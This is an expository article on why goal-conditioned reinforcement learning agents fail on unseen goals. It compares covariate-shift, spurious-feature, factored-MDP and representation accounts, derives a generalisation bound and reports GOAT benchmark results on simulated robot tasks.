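# Covariate shift, spurious features, factored MDPs and object-centric representations as accounts of failure on unseen goals

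## What does it mean for an agent to face a new goal?

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single agent to reach many different goals. The agent receives the goal as an input, along with a description of its surroundings. Training on some goals often fails to carry over to others. A robot arm that reliably pushes a block to any spot on the right half of a table may fail when the goal is a spot on the left, although the two tasks look much the same to a person. Wang, Zhao and colleagues write in *DSAP* that generalising to new goals in different environments "remains a central challenge" for such agents.

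Researchers have explained failures of this kind in at least four ways. Some point to a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use, which statisticians call covariate shift. Others blame spurious features, which are parts of the input that have no bearing on the right action but influence the agent anyway. Still others focus on the structure of the environment (factored MDPs) or on how the agent encodes the objects it sees (object-centric representations). These explanations overlap but come from different literatures, so comparing them requires a common vocabulary and a common example.

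### Policies that take a goal as input

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write an MDP as a tuple (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. R is the reward function, T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and p(s₀) is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

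A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), has the goal g as one more input. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, treat each goal as a yes-or-no test on states. A goal might demand that a block lie within some tolerance of a given point and leave the pose of the arm free. The reward then follows from the test. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, write it as

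r(s, a, g) = 1 if ‖φ(s) − g‖² ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise,

where φ(s) picks out of the state whatever the goal is about, such as the block's position, and δ is a threshold. This reward is sparse: an arm that leaves the block just outside the tolerance earns the same zero as an arm that never touches it. The policy's objective is the expected discounted sum of these rewards when the goal comes from some distribution p(g). New goals enter the problem here, because the p(g) of deployment need not be the p(g) of training.

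Sparse rewards slow learning because nearly all early attempts go unrewarded. Hindsight relabelling gets around this by taking a trajectory that missed its goal, replacing the goal with a state the trajectory did reach, and recomputing the rewards. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey player who misses the net to the right but can still conclude that the shot would have scored had the net been further right. The substitution is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the environment responds to them. In a toy problem where each action flips one bit of an n-bit string and the goal is a target string, a standard algorithm solved the task only up to n = 13. With relabelling, it easily solved strings of up to 50 bits.

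Much of the work on unseen goals further restricts the learner to a fixed dataset of past experience, with no chance to try anything out. This is called the offline setting. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a set of benchmark tasks for this setting, describes the aim as learning to reach any state in the dataset from any other in the fewest steps. Unlike an online agent, an offline agent that does badly on left-hand goals cannot practise them. Relabelling does not remove this restriction, because it takes its substitute goals from states that the trajectories reached. If the block never left the right half of the table in the dataset, relabelling can produce only right-hand goals.

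### Inputs, correct outputs and support

Supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that fits a function from inputs to correct outputs, has a compact way to describe differences between training and test. Write x for the input and y for the correct output. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x).

P(x) describes how often each input turns up, and P(y | x) describes which output is correct for it. For a goal-conditioned policy, x is the pair (s, g) and y is the action. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides an offline dataset the same way, into a distribution over state–goal pairs and a distribution over actions given the pair. The actions in a dataset come from the data-collecting policy and include its mistakes. Yang and colleagues therefore define the correct output through an expert policy, π_E(a | s,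 g), whose action for each state and goal serves as the labelling rule. The dataset may follow this policy only roughly.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. When P(y | x) changes, so that the same input calls for a different output, much of the literature calls it concept shift. Yang and colleagues assume that the expert's policy is stable across training and test, arguing that it is pointless to ask a learner to generalise when the expert cannot. Their generalisation bound depends on this assumption. Work on imitation learning uses the term "covariate shift" slightly differently. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) uses it for a mismatch between the distribution of the demonstrations and the distribution that the expert's own policy would produce.

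Covariate shift covers two situations of very unequal difficulty. In the first, an input is present in the training data but rare. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives the example of a survey that reaches some categories of people less easily than others, although the resulting model should classify all of them equally well. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2001) studies a classic correction, which is to weight each training example by P_test(x) / P_train(x) when fitting the model. Suppose left-hand goals make up 1 per cent of the training pairs and half of the test pairs. Each left-hand example gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, and each right-hand example a weight of about 0.5. The fit becomes noisy because a few examples carry half the weight, but it optimises for the test distribution.

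Now suppose the training data contain no left-hand goals. The denominator is then zero, and there are no examples to weight. Such goals lie outside the support of the training distribution. The support is, loosely, the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. For continuous quantities such as positions, a point is in the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has positive probability.

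Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that a training distribution determines P(y | x) only on its support. Outside the support, any values of P(y | x) are consistent with it, so training samples cannot show how far the labelling rule has changed there. If training contains only right-hand pushes, two experts who agree about all of them but disagree about every left-hand push fit the data equally well. An earlier version of the work, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), lists the names that different fields give to the assumption that rules this problem out: absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference, and support overlap in importance sampling.

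Calling a failure on left-hand goals covariate shift therefore assumes something about the task that right-hand data could not confirm. The assumption is plausible for pushing a block, because the geometry is the same on both sides. Yang and colleagues use an even simpler case, a point that moves in a plane. The best action is to move by g − s, the difference between the goal and the current position, with a cap on the size of each step. This formula holds everywhere in the plane, but that doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it from examples in one region.

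### The table task and its five conditions

In the test case with the arm and the block, the policy receives their positions and the coordinates of the goal. The block stays on the right half of the table in every training episode.

Yang and colleagues simulated a similar task, called Push Left-Right. They ran an already competent policy with noise and some random actions mixed in, and kept only trajectories whose achieved goals all lay on the right. This gave them 5,000 trajectories of 50 steps each. A policy trained to imitate this dataset succeeded on 78.9 per cent of goals when the block and goal were both on the right, but on only 25.6 per cent when the block started on the right and the goal was on the left.

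A new side of the table is only one of the things that can differ at test time. Five conditions, some of which need a small addition to the training set-up, separate the possibilities:

- (a) The goal lies on the left half. Nothing else changes.
- (b) The table's colour stops tracking the goal's side. The policy's input now includes the colour of the table top. In training the top was blue whenever the goal lay on the near side of the right half, and grey whenever it lay on the far side. At test either colour can go with either side. The colour never affects which push is right.
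- (c) Two blocks must end up together. Both stood on the table in training, but the arm only ever moved one of them in an episode. The goal now gives a position for each.
- (d) A mug takes the place of the block, and the policy sees the scene through a camera. In training the camera showed blocks only.
- (e) The surface is stickier. The policy's inputs look just as they did in training, but a push of the same force moves the block less far.

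In condition (a), the test inputs fall outside the training support while the expert's rule, by assumption, does not change. The input contains the state as well as the goal, so once the arm has pushed the block across the midline, the block's position is as unfamiliar as the goal and remains so for the rest of the episode. Push Left-Right allows for this by testing every combination of starting side and goal side.

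Condition (b) also meets the definition of covariate shift. A grey table with a near-side goal never occurred in training, and the correct push is the same as on a blue table. Yet the policy may have reached this goal a thousand times before. If it now fails, that is probably because it learned to rely on the table's colour.

Condition (c) is a case of what Park and colleagues call goal stitching. Their example is an agent that joins two pick-and-place behaviours to move two objects in one episode, although no episode in its data contains both. Each block's target can be familiar while the pair of targets is new. In (d) the image itself is unfamiliar, and the agent's success depends heavily on its encoder, the learned function that turns the image into the representation the policy uses.

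Unlike the other conditions, condition (e) changes the labelling rule. One task in *Hindsight Experience Replay* requires the arm to hit a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach and stops there because of friction. On a rougher table, the same strike falls short, so the correct action is different even though the state and goal are the same.

Whether a failure counts as covariate shift depends partly on what the designer lets the policy observe. If the policy receives a friction reading, a sticky surface is a new value of x, and the rule from state, goal and friction to action stays the same, so condition (e) becomes covariate shift. Kirk and colleagues' formalism, the contextual MDP, makes this choice explicit. It adds a variable, the context, which stays constant within an episode and can alter the reward, the starting state, the observations or the transitions. The agent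 may or may not observe the context. Conditions (a) and (c) alter the reward, (b) alters the observations, and (e) alters the transitions. Condition (d) alters the observations and probably the transitions, since a mug slides a little differently from a block.

### Four accounts of the failure

The comparison between these accounts comes from a few sentences in an appendix to the paper by Yang and colleagues. They noted that earlier work had studied several types of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, that is, success on inputs unlike those in training. They mentioned methods that handle spurious features, assume factored MDPs, or learn representations for different objects or scenes. They described their own problem as "essentially a type of covariate shift", but added that in practical applications "more than one type of OOD is generally involved."

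On the covariate-shift account, the policy fails because the state–goal pairs at test time come from regions with little or no training data, although the correct action for each pair has not changed.

On the spurious-feature account, an agent fails on a new goal because it relies on a part of the input that does not determine the right action. Han, Zheng and colleagues discuss one example, the backgrounds in camera images, in their work on goal-conditioned agents.

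The factored-MDP account assumes that an environment's state is a list of variables, each depending on only a few others at the previous step. On this account, a learner fails on new combinations of values because it does not exploit this structure.

The representation account places the fault in the encoder, which turns an unfamiliar object or scene into something the policy cannot use.

Conditions (a) to (d) correspond to these accounts in order, and (e) corresponds to none of them as long as the policy cannot observe the friction.

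The four accounts describe different kinds of things, so one failure can fall under several of them. Covariate shift is a relation between two distributions, a factored MDP is an assumption about the environment, and an object-centric representation is a way to build an encoder. Kirk and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must cope with new destinations, new cities, different weather and light, and different road surfaces. Driving in an unfamiliar town on a wet evening could change the goal, the starting state, the observations and the dynamics at once.

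The four accounts that Yang and colleagues compare all concern goal generalisation, which is whether an agent can reach a goal that was absent from training. Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the agent acts competently in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents ran past a relocated coin to the end of the level. An arm that leaves the block at the midline in condition (a) has failed to generalise, whereas an arm that pushes the block to the side its colour used to indicate in condition (b) comes closer to misgeneralisation, even though the arm's input included the correct goal.

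## What does the covariate-shift account assume and guarantee?

Yang and colleagues ask how far a learner can fall short of a stable expert π_E when the state–goal pairs x = (s, g) change. Training pairs come from a distribution P_train(x). Test pairs come from some other distribution P_test(x), which the learner never sees. The quantity they bound is the learner's suboptimality on test goals,

SubOpt(π) = E[V^E(s₀, g) − V^π(s₀, g)], with (s₀, g) drawn from P_test,

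where V^π(s₀, g) is the expected discounted return of policy π from starting state s₀ with goal g, and V^E is the same for the expert.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting, the correction by w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x) described above, rests on an identity. If ℓ(x) is the policy's loss at input x, then

Σ P_test(x) ℓ(x) = Σ P_train(x) w(x) ℓ(x),

so the weighted average loss on training data estimates the average loss at test. The identity needs the correct action at x to be the same in both distributions, which is what covariate shift supplies. It also needs P_train(x) > 0 wherever P_test(x) > 0. Under those conditions, as *Stratified Learning* (2021) recounts, the weighted maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the model with the lowest test loss.

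Convergence may take a lot of data. In the earlier example, the 1 per cent of training pairs with left-hand goals get weights of 50, so they carry half the total weight. A common rule of thumb for the precision of a weighted average is to divide the number of examples by the mean squared weight. That mean is about 25 here, so the 250,000 transitions in a dataset the size of Push Left-Right would be equivalent to about 9,900 unweighted ones. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a compromise that raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the dataset is equivalent to about 150,000 unweighted examples, but left-hand goals carry only 9 per cent of the weight instead of half.

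The theory is fairly encouraging when the density ratio is bounded. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) proves that an efficiently learnable problem stays learnable from polynomially many samples when the ratio is finite, although the shift could easily require orders of magnitude more data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, has a test error of at most twice the best achievable error plus terms that depend on the labelling rule and the input dimension.

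A bounded density ratio is a strong requirement, though. Suppose the block's displacement along one axis follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm in training and 20 cm at test. Both distributions have the whole line as their support, but the ratio of test density to training density is 0.5 at the centre, about 15 at 30 cm and about 200 at 40 cm, and it grows without bound. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes either that the ratio is bounded or that it is unbounded but the learner knows it exactly.

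In condition (a) the training data do not cover the test goals, so there is no density ratio to bound. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such uncovered test inputs as typical of high-dimensional problems. Unweighted fitting still finds the expert's rule if the policy class contains it and the data suffice to identify it. Weighting matters most when the policy class is too simple to fit every region well, so reducing errors in one region increases them in another.

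### Deriving the bound

Yang and colleagues do not know P_test, so they cannot correct for the shift and instead quantify its effect. Their main result, Theorem 3.1, takes four steps.

The derivation starts from a single starting state and goal. The total variation distance D_TV between two policies at a state is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. It is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. Policies that choose differently also end up in different states. Let ρ_π be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in each state–action pair, so that V^π is 1/(1 − γ) times the average reward under ρ_π. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, the value gap is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between ρ_E and ρ_π. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*,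 supply a lemma that limits this distance to 1/(1 − γ) times the average D_TV between the policies, taken over the states the expert visits. Together,

V^E − V^π ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · E[D_TV(π_E, π)], averaged over the expert's states.

*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) contains the same inequality for tasks without goals. Averaging the inequality over test pairs gives SubOpt(π) ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · ε_test(π_E, π), where ε_test is the mean policy distance when starts and goals come from P_test.

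The next step exchanges test pairs for training pairs:

ε_test(π_E, π) ≤ ε_train(π_E, π) + d₁, where d₁ = 2 sup |P_test(J) − P_train(J)|,

and the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all measurable sets J of inputs. D_TV never exceeds 1, so moving probability from some inputs to others cannot raise its average by more than the amount moved. The stable expert matters here because both sides of the inequality compare π with the same π_E. The step adapts a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, whose version has a further term for the difference between the two labelling rules. If the expert is stable, that term is zero.

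The learner does not have π_E either. It has a dataset from some behaviour policy π_b, and from this it builds a surrogate expert π̂_E by giving some actions more weight than others. Total variation is a true distance and obeys the triangle inequality, so

ε_train(π_E, π) ≤ ε_train(π̂_E, π) + ε_train(π̂_E, π_E).

Finally, an average over m samples replaces the expectation in the first of these terms. For a finite class Π of policies, a standard result adds a term that shrinks as m grows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

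SubOpt(π) ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · [ ε̂_train(π̂_E, π) + ε_train(π̂_E, π_E) + d₁ + √((log 2|Π| + log 1/δ) / 2m) ].

### What the terms imply for training

The leading term, the empirical imitation loss, measures how far the policy is from the surrogate expert on the training data, in total variation distance. A learner can reduce it through weighted imitation, which maximises the weighted log-likelihood of the actions in the dataset. This works because maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a small Kullback–Leibler divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

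How well that works depends on the expert estimation gap, the distance between the surrogate and the real expert. Yang and colleagues consider a surrogate proportional to π_b(a | s, g) · exp(β A(s, a, g)), where the advantage A estimates how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice, and β sets how strongly A counts. They warn that averaging can fail when the data contain several good solutions. If half the demonstrations push the block round an obstacle on the near side and half on the far side, a policy that averages them pushes the block straight into the obstacle. They therefore drop actions whose advantage falls below a threshold. A higher threshold leaves cleaner data but less of it, and errors in the advantage estimates widen the gap again.

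The last term falls as the number of samples grows, and Yang and colleagues use this to justify hindsight relabelling, which turns one trajectory into many examples. This justification is not very strong, because the standard result assumes independent samples, and ten relabelled copies of one push share the same states and actions. Relabelling probably helps more by changing P_train, since it spreads the training goals over every place the block reached.

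That leaves d₁, which depends only on the two distributions. No choice of policy changes it.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Yang and colleagues set γ to 0.98 in their experiments, and no reward exceeds 1, so no return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 50. The multiplier in front of the bracket is 2 × 50² = 5,000. Once the terms in the bracket add up to 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 50, the largest loss possible.

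d₁ is 0.01 when only one test goal in 200 comes from the left half of the table and the rest follow the training distribution. If all the test goals come from the left half, the training and test supports are disjoint and d₁ takes its maximum value of 2. The bound on the loss is then 10,000, although the largest possible loss is 50.

The other terms are no easier to keep small. With 250,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the sampling term stays below 0.01 only if the class contains at most about 10²⁰ policies, roughly as many as two 32-bit parameters can encode. The policy networks in the experiments have three layers of 256 units, and so far more than two parameters. The imitation loss is a problem when actions are continuous, because two deterministic policies are at total variation distance 1 wherever their actions differ at all. A push that is slightly too short therefore adds as much to the loss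 as a push in the opposite direction.

The bound is loose partly because it converts values to policy distances before changing the distribution. Suppose the order is reversed. For an optimal expert, the value gap on any start and goal lies between 0 and 50, so moving from training pairs to test pairs raises the average gap by at most 50 × d₁/2 = 25 d₁. One left-hand goal in 200 then raises the average gap by at most 0.25, as common sense would suggest. At d₁ = 2, this version also allows a loss of 50. Every such bound must allow that loss unless it restricts what the policy does outside the support, because a policy that is perfect on the right could do anything on the left.

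Disjoint supports therefore do not predict failure. In Push Left-Right, plain imitation still reached about a quarter of the left-hand goals from right-hand starts, and the bound would also have held if it had reached none or all of them.

### Uniform training data

If the designer does not know where test goals will fall, it seems sensible to prepare for the worst. Theorem 3.2 in the work by Yang and colleagues makes this precise. It considers every test distribution whose density is at most some constant C, which prevents the test from concentrating on a single point. Among training distributions, the uniform one then has the smallest worst-case distance,

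sup d₁ = 2(1 − 1/(C|𝒳|)),

where |𝒳| is the size of the input space. To see why, think of an adversary who chooses the test distribution. Against uniform training data, the adversary can do no better than to pack all the test probability into a region of size 1/C, which has a training probability of 1/(C|𝒳|). If the training data are not uniform, some region has less than its fair share, and the adversary picks that region.

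Suppose the left and right halves of the table together have 100 equally large cells for the goal, with everything else about the input fixed. If the test distribution must cover at least 50 cells, C is 0.02 and uniform training data give a worst case of d₁ = 1. Training data from the right half alone give d₁ = 2, because the adversary can choose the left half. Uniform coverage therefore halves the worst case, but that is not enough to make Theorem 3.1 useful. A worst case below 0.01 would require that no test cell be more than about 0.5 per cent likelier than under the uniform distribution, which would leave hardly any shift.

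The more serious limit is that reweighting can make data uniform only if they already cover the whole space. Yang and colleagues' theorem identifies the uniform distribution as the best target, and they propose weighting each training pair by the reciprocal of its density. Their GOAT algorithm approximates these weights using the disagreement among several value estimates. Reweighting produces distributions of the form h(x) P_train(x), with h(x) > 0. In the half-table dataset, density weights can make the corners of the right half count as much as its centre, but the left half stays empty whatever h is. To fill it, the designer would have to collect or generate left-hand pushes.

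### The shift caused by the learner's own actions

Shift comes from the policy as well as from new starts and goals, because the policy's actions determine which states it meets next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε in the states an expert visits can incur up to T²ε more loss than the expert over T steps. An early mistake may lead to states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the policy keeps making mistakes until the episode ends. With T = 50 and ε = 0.01, T²ε is 25, whereas the expected number of mistakes would be Tε = 0.5 if errors did not compound.

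This effect is why the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is squared in Theorem 3.1. The horizon here is 50 steps. One factor of 50 comes from adding up rewards over time, and the other from the learner's states drifting away from the expert's. Xu and colleagues give a small example, with two states that the agent can never leave, in which the gap does grow quadratically. They also show that the gap grows only linearly with the effective horizon for an adversarial method that matches the expert's whole state–action distribution, but this method must run the policy in the environment during training.

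DAgger, Ross and colleagues' algorithm, also leaves the offline setting. It runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again. The extra cost falls to uTε plus smaller terms, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can nudge a stray block back within a step or two, u is small. If a bad push sends the block off the table, u can be as large as T, and DAgger then gives no improvement. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents built on language models, where a student learns from a teacher's actions in states the student visited.

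The derivation by Yang and colleagues accounts for the difference between the learner's states and the expert's, but not for the difference between the expert's states and those in the dataset. Their imitation loss is an average over states the expert would visit, whereas the dataset contains states that the behaviour policy visited. They write that in practice they "omit the difference", so the algorithm does not quite minimise the loss that the theorem covers. In Push Left-Right, the behaviour policy acted at random with probability 0.3, so its paths could stray far from an expert's. The omission may do little harm, and some stray paths probably help because they show how to recover from a bad push.

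Researchers disagree about how serious compounding is. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that the quadratic dependence is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can query the expert. But according to *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), a learner with unlimited data reaches zero error whenever its policy class contains the expert, and all the benchmarks the paper examined from the recent literature fall in this easy regime.

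Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the strongest version of the objection. They analyse plain imitation with the logarithmic loss by comparing the probabilities that learner and expert give to entire trajectories, whereas the older argument counts errors at each step and then multiplies by the horizon. For a deterministic expert in a policy class Π that uses the same parameters at every step, their bound is proportional to R log|Π| / n, where R is the range of the total reward and n is the number of demonstrations. This bound is independent of the horizon if R is fixed, and grows linearly with it if each step can earn a reward of up to 1. With stochastic experts, the dependence can still be quadratic. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with the horizon.

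These results suggest that the factor of 5,000 is too pessimistic for many tasks, but they do not apply to left-hand goals. Foster and colleagues compare the learner and the expert in the same environment, with the same distribution of starts, so their guarantee for an arm trained on right-hand demonstrations covers only right-hand tasks.

### Distances that depend on the policy class

Ben-David and colleagues identified two faults in the distance d₁. Finite samples from arbitrary distributions are not enough to estimate it accurately, and it is too strict because it takes the worst case over all measurable sets, including sets on which no available model would make a mistake. Under d₁, a goal one centimetre beyond the midline and a goal at the far edge of the table count as equally far from the training goals.

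Their alternative looks only at sets on which two models in the class H disagree. Call the largest difference in probability that training and test give to such a set, times two, the class divergence d_HΔH. For yes-or-no classification and any model h in H,

error_test(h) ≤ error_train(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ,

plus a term for sampling error. Here λ is the combined training and test error of the single model that does best on both distributions together. If λ is large, no model in the class suits both distributions, and training on one cannot be expected to serve the other.

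Suppose every rule in a class determines whether to push left or right using only the displacement between block and goal. The training pushes are all within the right half, and the test pushes are all within the left half, with the same mix of displacements. The two sets of inputs are disjoint, so d₁ = 2. But each rule gives the same output for pushes with the same displacement in either half, so d_HΔH = 0. If one rule is correct everywhere, λ is also zero, and the bound guarantees the same error in both halves.

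A neural network that receives absolute coordinates has no such restriction and can easily separate the two halves, so its class divergence is close to 2 and the guarantee disappears. Real networks do treat the two halves differently. In Yang and colleagues' Push Left-Right test, plain imitation reached 78.9 per cent of goals for pushes within the right half but 20.9 per cent for pushes within the left, although the geometry is much the same.

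For a class of finite complexity, one can estimate the divergence from inputs alone. Ben-David and colleagues describe a related procedure, which trains a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the divergence. A designer could do this for a robot arm with a list of the intended goals and no demonstrations for them. Measuring λ is harder because it would require correct actions for the test goals. The bound also concerns single decisions, so applying it to a 50-step task would bring back some dependence on the horizon.

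### Why covariate shift alone gives no guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a stable labelling rule cannot make up for a large divergence or a large λ. In its simplest example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. Training uses every second point, all with label 0, and the test uses the points in between, all with label 1. No point occurs in both sets, so a single labelling rule fits all the points and the covariate-shift assumption holds. Any interval contains nearly the same share of the training points as of the test points, so the divergence can be arbitrarily small for threshold rules, which switch label once along the line. But a threshold rule that labels every training point correctly is wrong on nearly all the test points.

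Reweighting can help or hurt, depending on the test labels. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The rule must give label 1 below some threshold and label 0 above it. The best threshold for the training data is 0.7, which misclassifies only the inputs above 0.9. All the test inputs lie above 0.9, so reweighting moves the threshold to 1 and changes the prediction for every test input from 0 to 1. Test accuracy rises from 0% to 100% if the test labels are 1, and falls from 100% to 0% if they are 0. The learner has the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled test inputs in both cases.

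In the second case, as it stands, the labelling rule changes. The proof of the general theorem removes this flaw by alternating training and test points within the last tenth, so that no input appears in both sets. The theorem states that, for any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling rule consistent with covariate shift and a small λ gives a test error of at least one half, with probability at least one half. A second theorem gives the same result for covariate shift and a small divergence. A small divergence and a small λ together suffice, even without covariate shift. The authors conclude that the covariate-shift assumption is "in a sense irrelevant in this setting".

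Overlapping support does not by itself make the covariate-shift assumption sufficient either. Ben-David and colleagues note that their counterexamples still hold if every test point has a tiny training probability, since a sample of realistic size will miss those points. This is compatible with the positive results for bounded ratios, because a tiny training probability makes the ratio of test to training probability enormous. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner add that even under very strong assumptions about how training and test are related, the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the domain grows.

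The covariate-shift account correctly identifies what is missing from the training data of an arm that has only pushed blocks on the right. It also explains why collecting more right-hand demonstrations, or reweighting them, cannot determine what the arm should do on the left. It is much less useful for distinguishing kinds of failure. The left-hand goals in (a), the new combination of blocks in (c) and the unfamiliar mug in (d) all give d₁ = 2. In (b), where the table's colour is no longer correlated with the goal's side, d₁ = 1 because half of the test inputs are colour–goal pairs that never occurred in training. On the sticky surface in (e), d₁ = 0, but the policy may still fail because the expert's rule has changed.

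The account also cannot explain why one policy does better than another on the same unseen goals. A policy that has learned to move the block by g − s can have the same training loss as one that has memorised a response for each region of the right half. Since they also share a dataset and d₁, Theorem 3.1 then gives both the same bound. The policies differ in how they generalise from the right half to the left, which no term in the bound measures.

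## How well do methods built on that account reach unseen goals?

Theorem 3.1 gives no guarantee for left-hand goals, but its terms suggest what a training algorithm should improve. Yang and colleagues combined these suggestions in an algorithm called GOAT (Generalizable Offline goAl-condiTioned RL) and in 2023 tested it on goals outside its training data.

### How GOAT trains a policy

GOAT extends an earlier weighted-imitation method, WGCSL (weighted goal-conditioned supervised learning). It repeats three steps on batches of recorded transitions.

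It begins with hindsight relabelling, taking each substitute goal from a later point in the same trajectory.

Next it updates five value networks, which start from different random weights. Each estimates an action-value function Q(s, a, g), which is the discounted return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy towards g. The average of the five estimates for the policy's own action gives the state's value, V(s, g). If a recorded action led from s to s′ with reward r, its advantage is

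A(s, a, g) = r + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g).

Finally, the policy imitates the recorded actions, with each action's log-likelihood multiplied by

exp(2A) · ε(A) · u(s, g).

The first factor is the advantage weight, which GOAT caps at 10. The second is a filter that equals 1 if the advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 if it is below. On most tasks the threshold rises during training until only the top fifth of recent advantages exceed it. A push that knocked the block away from the goal then has almost no influence.

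Only u addresses the shift in goals. It stands in for the reciprocal-density weights of Theorem 3.2, because densities are hard to estimate when states have many dimensions. Networks that have seen many similar examples tend to agree, so GOAT takes the standard deviation of the five value estimates, rescales it to a number d between 0 and 1, and sets

u = min(1, tanh(kd) + 0.5),

where k is a strength that the designer chooses. Since u always lies between 0.5 and 1, it can make one pair count at most twice as much as another. In the earlier example of rare left-hand goals, exact reweighting would make a left-hand pair count about 100 times as much as a right-hand one. GOAT therefore moves the data only slightly towards uniformity.

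A variant trains the value networks with expectile regression, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. At the lower of Yang and colleagues' two settings, the penalty for an overestimate is nine times that for an underestimate of the same size, so the estimates end up low.

### A point moving in a plane

The first test used the moving point described earlier. The training trajectories lay mainly in the upper half of a circle of radius 10. Yang and colleagues then set goals all around that circle and around another of radius 20. About half of the goals on the smaller circle were familiar, and those on the larger one lay well beyond the training goals.

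With ten noise-free expert trajectories, GOAT reached 86 per cent of the goals at radius 10 and 48 per cent at radius 20. Plain imitation reached 67 per cent at radius 10 and nearly matched GOAT at radius 20, with 45 per cent. The difference was much larger with ten noisy trajectories, where imitation fell to 29 and 6 per cent while GOAT rose to 94 and 69 per cent. With fifty noisy trajectories, GOAT reached 100 and 92 per cent.

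Much of GOAT's advantage here seems to come from ignoring bad actions, since it had little advantage at radius 20 when there were no bad actions. GOAT itself also improved on noisy data, but that may be because noise scatters the trajectories over more of the plane.

### The robot benchmark

The larger test has nine groups of simulated tasks. In some, a robot arm reaches for a point or pushes, lifts or slides an object. In others, a robotic hand moves its fingers into position. For most groups, the dataset contains only trajectories that stayed in one region, such as the right half of the table or the area near the starting point. Nine tasks use starts and goals from the training region, and 17 include starts or goals outside it. Yang and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested it on 200 random goals per task.

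They compared GOAT with several other offline methods. IQL (implicit Q-learning) is also weighted imitation, but it learns its values using only actions in the dataset. GoFAR is another weighted-imitation method, which ran without relabelling. CQL (conservative Q-learning) works differently. It trains a policy to choose the action with the highest estimated value, and lowers the estimates for actions that the dataset does not contain. This is a form of pessimism. Average success rates were:

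| Method | Familiar tasks (%) | Unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT with expectile regression | 91.2 | 70.9 |
| GOAT | 90.3 | 67.9 |
| WGCSL | 88.1 | 62.1 |
| IQL | 89.3 | 60.0 |
| CQL | 68.7 | 46.5 |
| GoFAR | 83.3 | 40.5 |
| Plain imitation | 59.5 | 21.7 |

Four of the 17 unseen tasks combine an unfamiliar start with a goal in the familiar region, for example pushing a block from left to right. They test how well a method handles unfamiliar states more than unfamiliar goals. Leaving them out barely changes the averages, which become 65.8 per cent for GOAT, 60.0 for WGCSL and 46.3 for CQL.

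The averages cover a wide range of results. GOAT reached 99 per cent of left-hand targets when the arm only had to move its gripper there, but 29 per cent of distant targets when it had to slide a puck to them. A distant target probably needs a harder strike than most in the data, so the agent must produce an unfamiliar action as well as handle an unfamiliar goal.

### Where the improvement comes from

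Yang and colleagues started from plain imitation and added GOAT's components one at a time. Average success on the 17 unseen tasks rose as follows:

- plain imitation: 21.7 per cent
- with relabelling: 28.8
- with advantage weights: 53.1
- with data selection, which completes WGCSL: 62.1
- with five value networks instead of one: 63.4
- with the disagreement weight, which completes GOAT: 67.9
- with expectile regression: 70.9

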